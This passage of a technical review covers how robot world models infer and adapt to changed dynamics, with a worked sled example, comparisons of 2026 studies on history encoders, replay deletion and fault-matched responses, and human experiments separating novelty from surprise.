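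The history must also contain enough information to infer z. If outcomes scatter by 0.1 m/s, one step from 2 m/s gives an estimate of the sled's friction with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A step from 0.2 m/s gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 50 points, and a sled at rest gives no information about friction.

Finally, the model has to use the evidence, which randomising z in training does not ensure. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) describes a grid world in which a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall after every move. The agent's position then gives some information about the wind's direction, which a model without memory can use. A history encoder may add little in such a test, and a good score there doesn't show that a model can infer hidden dynamics from past transitions.

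### History encoders and rapid motor adaptation

In a common design, a history encoder takes recent states and actions and outputs ẑ, an estimate of the current dynamics. Another network then uses ẑ and the current state to choose the next action or predict the next state.

Rapid motor adaptation, which *RMA* (2021) introduced for legged robots, is an influential early version. In simulation, where the designers know the true conditions e, such as friction and payload, a network compresses them into a short vector z = μ(e). The walking policy trains with z as an extra input. An adaptation module φ then learns to estimate z from the recent history by minimising

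‖φ(recent states and actions) − z‖²

On the real robot, e is unknown, so the policy uses φ's estimate of z instead. If φ were trained only on runs that used the true z, its training data would not show how the robot behaves when the estimates are wrong. During training, the robot therefore walks using φ's estimates from the start, even while they are poor, and the designers pair the resulting histories with the true z.

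*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses a history of 70 steps, or about two seconds. Ten steps after a change, 60 of the 70 still come from the old conditions, so to react quickly, the encoder must learn to give the latest steps more weight.

RMA passes its estimate to a policy, but a dynamics model can also use such an estimate. In *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of four hidden numbers. These numbers rescale and shift the internal features of the networks that represent the robot's inertia and potential energy, while all conditions share the remaining parameters. After training, the model uses only the mean, so its predictions do not reflect any uncertainty captured by the variance. It updates its estimate from new observations but does not forecast future changes.

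### Four studies from 2026

Recent experiments use prediction errors more directly. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) feeds each error back into the model's memory. In *T2-Z* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a robot tries an action or two and then searches for the z that best explains the results. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) trains a small correction on three episodes. Zhang, Xia and colleagues judge each residual against the learner's uncertainty.

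| Study | Detection | Prediction | Task performance | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ε-WM* | not measured | measured | in simulation | recorded flights only |
| Zhou and colleagues | not measured | measured | in simulation and on a robot | robot arm |
| Suliga and colleagues | not measured | measured | in simulation and on a robot | robot arm |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | a probability for each step, but no detection or false-alarm rates | measured | tracking accuracy, in simulation and on a robot | wheel-legged robot with an arm |

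The studies therefore provide much better evidence on whether a model can recover from changed dynamics than on whether a monitor can recognise them.

### Failed leg joints and aircraft faults

The model in *ε-WM* combines three networks that stay fixed after training. At each step, the prediction error updates two corrections for each network, a fast one that fades by 20% per step and a slow one that persists. The error also changes how much weight each network gets. The model reads 64 steps of history and then predicts the next 40 steps (2 seconds) without new observations.

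In one test, a simulated two-legged runner lost all power in one leg joint, and the fault moved to another joint every 100 steps. The model's average prediction error was 25.7% lower than that of the best of ten other models, which also adapted to recent history. The identity of the failed joint was never an input, but a simple classifier could identify it from the fast memory with a balanced accuracy of 89%, compared with 20% for guessing. The model had therefore inferred z from the history and stored it. The model also used the prediction errors, since replacing them with errors from another run made predictions worse on all five simulated datasets, by 23% to 149%.

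The aircraft data come from real flights in which the engine or a control surface failed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the autopilot's commands instead of the recorded control-surface and throttle outputs, because those outputs freeze at the failure and would reveal it. Their model's error was 13.1% lower than the closest competitor's, but the test data came from only 14 flights and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Recorded flights also can't show what would have happened if the model had controlled the aircraft.

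The control experiment used a simulated runner with failing joints and the same planner for every model. The new model had the highest average return, 93.1, and the next best had 79.3. For six of the ten competing models, the interval for the difference in return from the new model included zero.

Some of the measurements might serve as an alarm for changed dynamics. In two example runs, the one-step error jumped to 4.3 and 31.8 times its previous value when a robot arm picked up a payload and its joint friction changed. On average, the slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it, but no farther than usual after a brief disturbance. A monitor might use this difference to ignore brief disturbances, though someone would first have to set a threshold and count the false alarms.

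### Fitting friction, gravity and mass after one trial

The world model in *T2-Z* predicts video from a starting image, the robot's actions and 32 numbers that represent the hidden conditions. Training alternates between updating the model with these numbers fixed and updating the numbers with the model fixed. No one specifies what the numbers should represent. In a new environment, the model stays fixed, and 40 optimisation steps fit the numbers to the outcomes of one or two trial runs. The model then predicts the results of other actions, and the robot carries out the action with the best predicted result.

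| Hidden condition | Position error, standard → fitted (pixels) | Task success, standard → fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 11.1 → 3.9 | 32% → 72% |
| Gravity | 21.4 → 7.3 | 24% → 82% |
| Mass of a struck object | 21.9 → 6.5 | 39% → 61% |
| Mass and friction together | 16.0 → 8.1 | 35% → 70% |
| Mass of a ball (real robot) | 28.4 → 14.5 | 0% → 63% |

The "standard" model has no hidden variable and does not adapt. A history encoder given the same trial runs did better than the standard model but usually worse than fitting. It succeeded in 52% of the simulated tasks on average, compared with 74% for fitting. But for gravity, the encoder's position error of 5.9 pixels was lower than fitting's. The real-robot results are rough. All the success rates for the ball are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests about eight trials.

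The fitted numbers also support the hidden-variable argument. When only friction varied, they lined up in order of friction. When mass and friction both varied, they spread out along two directions, one mostly for each factor. But the model was trained on data in which these factors were deliberately varied, with 35 levels of friction for the first test and 84 combinations of mass and friction for the second.

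### A box with a hidden weight

Suliga and colleagues used a pretrained camera-based model to push a box across a table. On the real robot, the model succeeded in 86.7% of runs with an ordinary box, but in none when a hidden weight moved the box's centre of mass to the right. Both boxes look the same, so no input-based score could distinguish them before the first push.

Their method keeps the original model fixed and, instead of estimating z, trains small corrections inside the predictor and on its output, using the differences between predicted and observed image features. Training on three episodes (24 frames in total) raised success on the real robot to 90% over 30 runs. In simulation, success rose from zero to 56.7%. In another real-robot test, where a cloth under half of the track changed the friction, the corrections raised success from 3.3% to 100%, but the cloth was visible to the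 cameras.

A control experiment shows why lower prediction error isn't enough. Suliga and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on the ordinary box and applied it to the weighted one. It achieved 95% of the error reduction in the side camera's features and 72% in the wrist camera's. But the robot succeeded in only 6% of runs, compared with 72% for the correction trained on the weighted box. Most of the error reduction came from repairing a general weakness of the model unrelated to the weight. A monitor that tracked only the average residual could therefore report a recovery while the robot kept failing.

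The correction also lowered success with the ordinary box in simulation, from 85.3% to 54%. One would expect this drop if the correction had replaced one rule with another instead of adding an estimate of which rule applies.

### Weighing a residual against the learner's uncertainty

Zhang, Xia and colleagues come closest to separating the two mismatches. Their learner uses a Gaussian process to predict the residual of a simple motion model, and it asks whether each new error r is routine or comes from some unusual condition. Let A be the learner's own variance at the current input, Σ the routine noise variance, and κ a constant above 1 that widens the noise for unusual conditions. In one dimension, the two explanations predict variances of

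S₀ = A + Σ  and  S₁ = A + κΣ

With a prior probability p of an unusual condition, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability ρ:

log[ρ/(1 − ρ)] = log[p/(1 − p)] − ½ log(S₁/S₀) + ½ r² (1/S₀ − 1/S₁)

The table applies this to the sled's Gaussian process, with κ = 25 and p = 5%.

| Case | Error r (m/s) | Learner's standard deviation √A | Probability of an unusual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, old friction | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
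| 2 m/s, raised friction | 0.4 | 0.01 | 95% |
| 5 m/s, old friction | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 m/s, raised friction | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6% |

Like the normalised residual, this probability is high only for the change at the familiar speed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the error grows while A stays bounded, and returns to the prior as A grows while the error stays typical for that level of uncertainty.

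The learner then multiplies the weight of each update by 1 − ρ, so unusual transitions barely affect it. This suits brief disturbances such as a shove. In simulation, the robot was pushed with 100 newtons in three directions, and ρ rose towards 1 during each push and fell back afterwards. The arm's position error returned to about 0.01 m, whereas an online learner without this weighting recovered more slowly. On the real robot, ρ responded in the same way to three shoves by hand. These are a few plotted examples with large forces, so they don't show how often ρ would fail to rise after a small change or would rise when nothing had changed.

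### Kinds of change that training never varied

Critics usually reply that the hidden-variable argument covers only changes someone anticipated. According to Zhou and colleagues, RMA adapts to five factors chosen in advance. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) objects that hidden-parameter models "assume the agent knows what it does not know".

The sled example provides a test of this reply. Suppose the models trained at all speeds on surfaces where friction removes 5% to 40% of the sled's speed at each step, and they estimate friction well. On the ordinary 10% surface, a headwind absent from training now removes a further 0.4 m/s at each step. From 2 m/s, the sled slows to 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 m/s, exactly as it would with 30% friction. After 25 such pushes, the models' estimate of 30% looks accurate to about one percentage point. The history resembles many in the training data, and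 the models agree that a sled at 5 m/s will slow to 3.5 m/s, but it slows to 4.5 − 0.4 = 4.1 m/s.

Before the fast run, every input-based score is low even though the prediction is wrong, which is the original problem again. Afterwards, the residual is 0.6 m/s, more than five times the expected standard deviation. The fast run implies a friction of 18% and the slow ones implied 30%, so no single value fits both. To look for this kind of conflict, a monitor could fit z to recent transitions and check how much error remains. The method in *T2-Z* already minimises that error, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it as an alarm.

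A model trained without wind has no input for it and no data on its effects, even though a defender of the objection can in principle always add wind to z and make the full rule fixed again.

The experiments only partly test whether a model that infers the current dynamics from recent history can handle changes it didn't see in training. For one dataset, *ε-WM* multiplied gravity, joint damping and body mass by factors between 0.3 and 3.4 in training. When the test range widened to between 0.2 and 5.1, the model's lead over its closest competitor shrank from 16.4% to 5.9%, and the interval for the difference included zero. The wider range added more extreme values of the same three quantities, so it didn't test a new kind of change. The lead over other models also doesn't show how much the model's own error grew.

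The hidden-weight experiment is a closer test, because the pretrained model failed completely and the correction method needed no description of what had changed. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* also detects distinct patterns of transitions as they occur, without assuming in advance which variables matter, and gives the model a label for each pattern as an extra input. Both methods can handle a change that nobody listed beforehand, but only after observing its outcomes.

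## Experiments on whether the two mismatches need different responses

An agent has little reason to distinguish novel states from changed dynamics unless they need different responses. The main hypothesis is that the agent should treat old data differently in each case. When it reaches a novel state, its old records are still correct and it needs to add to them. After the dynamics change, old records from the affected states are misleading, and the agent should give them less weight or delete them.

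When someone first pushes the sled at 5 m/s, deleting the 100 records from 2 m/s would discard good data without improving the prediction at 5 m/s. If the ground becomes rougher, those same records continue to bias the prediction at 2 m/s towards the old result. The Gaussian process's variance also shrinks as new records arrive, even though they contradict the old ones.

### How much weight old data deserve

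Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple case. An agent estimates one number, such as the sled's average change in speed at 2 m/s, from n_old records made before a change and n_new records made after it. Each record has noise variance σ², and the true value has moved by M. If the old average gets weight β and the new average gets 1 − β, the expected squared error is

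β²M² + β²σ²/n_old + (1 − β)²σ²/n_new

The first term comes from the outdated records and the other two come from noise. The error is smallest when

β = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

The table applies this to the sled, with 100 old records, 10 new ones and noise of 0.1 m/s. Errors are root-mean-square values in m/s.

| Speed now lost per step | Best weight on old data | Error with best weight | Error with all records pooled | Error with new records only |
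|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 91% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 11% | 67% | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| 12% | 37% | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| 30% | 0.6% | 0.032 | 0.364 | 0.032 |

So the hypothesis holds for large changes but not for small ones. When the loss rises from 10% to 11%, the old records are slightly wrong, but there are so many that deleting them makes the estimate worse.

### Deleting old data by age

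Iten and colleagues' error bound includes a term for drift in the dynamics, and they propose two algorithms to limit that term. One empties the data buffer at fixed intervals, and the other keeps only the most recent episodes. Both add a bonus for model uncertainty during planning, which sends the agent to states where it has little recent data.

The bonus and the deletion work well together because deletion turns a state with changed dynamics into a novel one, and an ordinary uncertainty score can then guide the collection of new data. For example, deleting the sled's 100 old records would raise the Gaussian process's standard deviation at 2 m/s from 0.01 back to 1 m/s, as if nobody had ever tried that speed.

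Their main theorem bounds the regret, which is the return the agent loses compared with the best policy for each episode's dynamics, added up over N episodes. If the agent keeps at most p episodes of data, the regret is at most of the order of

N √(γ³/p) + γ p^(3/2) P

apart from logarithmic factors. P limits the total change in the dynamics, and γ measures how much information p episodes could carry. Keeping more data shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If γ grows slowly and p is about √N, the bound grows as (1 + P)N^(3/4), so the average loss per episode approaches zero as long as P also grows slowly. If the agent keeps everything, the second term grows as N^(3/2), which is useless because regret cannot grow faster than N.

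Iten and colleagues conclude that limiting old data is necessary, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. A useless upper bound doesn't prove that an agent with all its data must fail.

In their experiments, when a simulated pendulum's maximum torque fell by half, an agent that kept all its data kept losing return at a steady rate, while both new algorithms recovered. Simulated robots with gradually weakening actuators gave similar results. On a real radio-controlled car, the throttle began to weaken at episode 14. After 30 episodes, the version that periodically deleted data completed a parking manoeuvre, but the version that kept all its data did not.

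These comparisons do not isolate the effect of deletion. In the neural network experiments, the new algorithms also periodically moved the model and policy weights partway back to random values, which strongly affected performance. The baseline had no forgetting mechanism. Iten and colleagues also tuned the amount of data to keep for each task, from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker.

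### Small changes and changes that reverse

Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained DreamerV3 agents to control a simulated walker and started each comparison from the same saved agent, so the agents differed mainly in which stored transitions they trained on. One agent used all the stored transitions, and another used only the newest 10,000. A third kept a deliberately diverse sample, and a fourth gave less weight to transitions that its current model predicted badly. The table gives average returns over five runs.

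| Change | Everything | Newest only | Diverse sample | Weighted by prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 | 163 |
| One actuator permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 | 246 |
| Half strength and full strength in alternation | 481 | 290 | 484 | 464 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 | 936 |

Deleting old transitions helped after both permanent changes. It hurt when the original dynamics kept returning, because the deleted transitions would have become correct again. Age was also a poor guide to which transitions were outdated in that case, since a random outdated transition was older than a random current one with probability only 0.54, compared with 1.00 after the permanent changes. The size of the change mattered too, as the formula predicts. Using only the newest data began to help when the actuators had lost between 40% and 50%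 of their strength.

The diverse sample did best in all three tests with a change, so an agent may not have to choose between keeping all its data and keeping only recent data. Weighting transitions by prediction error gave nearly the same results as using everything, probably because a model trained mostly on old transitions predicts them well, so they keep their weight. Prediction error may therefore be a poor guide to which transitions are obsolete, even when it reveals a change.

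In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026), the agent deletes all but its newest 10,000 transitions when a CUSUM test on the world model's prediction loss raises an alarm. When gravity doubled, this agent's average return was 414, compared with 260 for an agent that kept all its data and 351 for one that restarted its dynamics model from scratch. When gravity rose by 50%, deletion lowered the later return from about 900 to about 716. These comparisons used the known time of the change to trigger the response, instead of the alarm. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it. The study covers one task, with three runs per condition.

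All these changes affected the robot wherever it went, so deleting old data by age is suitable. The hypothesis, however, concerns old data at the affected states. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a method closer to the hypothesis, in which the agent deletes only old samples near newly observed ones. This keeps the model accurate elsewhere, but the paper describes changes in the reward, not the dynamics.

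The part of the hypothesis about novel states has even less support. Deleting valid data hurt performance in the run without any change (735 against 936), but none of these experiments put a robot in novel states with unchanged dynamics and compared the two responses there.

### Matching the response to the fault

Some responses don't involve training data. *TRIAGE* leaves the policy fixed and changes how a simulated robot arm acts while it lifts a cube. If the Mahalanobis distance of an observation is too large, the system replaces the observation with a cleaner one. If the residual is too large, it reduces the commanded action by 30%. The pooled version applies both responses whenever either score crosses its threshold. The table gives success rates over 1,000 episodes.

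| Controller | No fault | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always clean the observation | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always weaken the action | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Pooled alarm, both responses | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate alarms, matched responses | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

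Using the wrong response lowered success compared with using none. Weakening the actions did so when the sensors were noisy, and cleaning accurate observations did so when the cube was heavy. With the heavy cube, the pooled controller also did slightly worse than the unmodified one. The 2.3-point gap is about the size of the sampling error, but the pooled controller did worse in all four tests of altered mass or friction.

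The cleaning step in *TRIAGE* averages five new sensor readings generated from the simulator's true state, an advantage that a real robot would not have. The study also compares changed dynamics with corrupted observations, not with novel states. An accurately measured novel state would also increase the Mahalanobis distance, so the system would clean a correct reading.

### Acting to find out which response is needed

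To choose the right response, an agent must tell which kind of mismatch it faces, and passive observation may not be enough. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, describe a wheeled robot that drifts off course because either its estimate of its position is wrong or one of its wheels is loose. The robot needs to know how its wheels respond to check its position, but it needs to know its position to check its wheels. They propose that the robot stop pursuing its goal and make test movements, such as shifting its weight, to find out which problem it has.

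In the sled example, speedometer readings of 2.0 and then 1.4 m/s could result from either rougher ground or a speedometer that has started to under-read. One more coasting step would distinguish the two, because the next reading would be 0.98 m/s on rougher ground and 1.26 m/s with the faulty speedometer.

To decide when a robot should experiment, they propose the mutual information between its state and its dynamics, I(s; θ), which measures how much learning one would reveal about the other. Because this is hard to compute, they instead add two scores, one for uncertainty about the dynamics and one for uncertainty about the state. The sum can be high even when the mutual information is zero, for example when a robot is unsure of both its position and its payload but neither provides any information about the other. The state score also depends on the share of hidden sensors and the length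 of the action delay, which the experimenters set themselves and a deployed robot might not know.

The loose wheel is only an illustration. The experiment used a simulated two-legged walker and measured the harm from combined faults, not the benefit of test movements. In one severe case, hiding some sensors reduced performance by 19% and delaying the actions reduced it by 27%. Together they reduced it by 77%, well above the 46% sum of the separate losses. The combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of 120 configurations. The dynamics models were also frozen, so they could not have learned from a test movement. The actuator probes of Nguyen and Huynh, described earlier, are better evidence that deliberate actions can reveal a fault.

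### Novelty and surprise in people

*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to unfamiliar states and to changed transitions. Twelve participants moved between ten images, looking for an eleventh that marked the goal. At each image they chose one of four buttons, and pressing a given button at a given image always led to the same next image. Seven images formed a path to the goal, and three were traps that led back to the start of the path. The participants had seen all the images beforehand but did not know how they were connected.

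The first search took 118 clicks on average, compared with about 10,000 for random clicking. After participants had reached the goal five times, the experimenters swapped two images on the path without telling them. Every image was still familiar, but some buttons now led somewhere else, so the dynamics had changed. The next search took 68 clicks. Participants kept making good choices at the unaffected images and soon learned new ones at the swapped images.

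Xu and colleagues define the novelty of an image s from how often the participant has seen it:

N(s) = −log [(C(s) + 1) / (t + 11)]

C(s) is the number of visits to that image and t is the total number of visits to all images. Surprise depends on what the participant expected after choosing button a at image s:

S = (1/11) / P̂(s′ | s, a)

P̂(s′ | s, a) = [n(s, a, s′) + ε] / [n(s, a) + 11ε]

Here n counts the remembered transitions and ε is a small constant. The numerator of S is the probability of the outcome if the environment has just changed and any of the 11 images could follow. The denominator is its probability under the participant's current model. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise. S is closer to a normalised residual than to the raw residual often called surprise in work on world models, because it is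 large only when the participant had good reason to expect something else.

Surprise also determines how much the model forgets. After each transition, the remembered counts for that image and button are multiplied by 1 − γ, where

γ = mS / (1 + mS)

and m reflects how changeable the environment is. The model then adds 1 to the count for the outcome that occurred. The table shows the effect with ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, chosen for illustration.

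| Outcome | Surprise | Share of old count kept |
|---|---|---|
| The usual result of a button pressed 20 times | 0.09 | 99% |
| Any result of a button never pressed before | 1 | no old count |
| A new result of a button pressed 20 times | 183 | 5% |

This treatment follows from the hypothesis. The model discounts old data only for the state and action whose outcome contradicted them, so a first visit doesn't erase any data.

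In the full model, novelty acts as a reward that encourages exploration, while surprise increases the learning rate. Xu and colleagues compared this model with 12 alternatives by fitting each one to some participants and predicting the other participants' choices. The full model predicted best overall. Novelty mattered most during the first search, and surprise improved the predictions in the search after the swap. The fitted learning rate was 0.06 after expected outcomes and more than eight times higher after very surprising ones. The participants seemed to choose mostly by habit and to use their model of the environment mainly to notice when something had changed.

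The experiment was small for a model with 18 free parameters, and it tested only one change. Its layout also favoured novelty-seeking, because participants kept falling into the traps and because the images they had seen least were close to the goal.

### What human behaviour can show about detectors

A follow-up, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), removed that advantage by adding a region of 50 images in which most buttons led to a random image in the same region. The three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each of the 57 participants could reach only one. Those who could reach only the 2-franc goal kept exploring the random region and did not search any less over the four later rounds. Some participants explored it even after finding the 4-franc goal, although no other goal was worth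 more.

Novelty-seeking again explained the choices best, ahead of seeking surprise or information. An agent that sought information would have lost interest once it had learned the region was random, but novelty fades much more slowly there because the visits are spread over 50 images. A robot that copied this behaviour could therefore waste time on rarely visited states without learning anything useful about its dynamics.

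The forgetting rule from the first experiment would also work badly in such a region. With the settings in the table and 61 possible states, almost every random outcome would look like evidence of a change. The total count for a button would level off at about three, far too few to learn that 50 outcomes are equally likely. The rule needs an estimate of how random outcomes usually are, just as a normalised residual needs an accurate σ.

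These studies show that one learner can use two signals for two purposes, and that neither signal alone explains how people behave. They don't show that a robot would perform better with the same design, because they compare models by how well they predict human choices, not by how well each response works. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their model may be a useful summary of the data without being the process that people use.

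Detection was also unusually easy in the first experiment because each button always had the same result, so one unexpected image proved that something had changed. A robot with noisy sensors may need many steps to reach the same conclusion. Neither experiment measured how often people would relearn transitions that had not changed.
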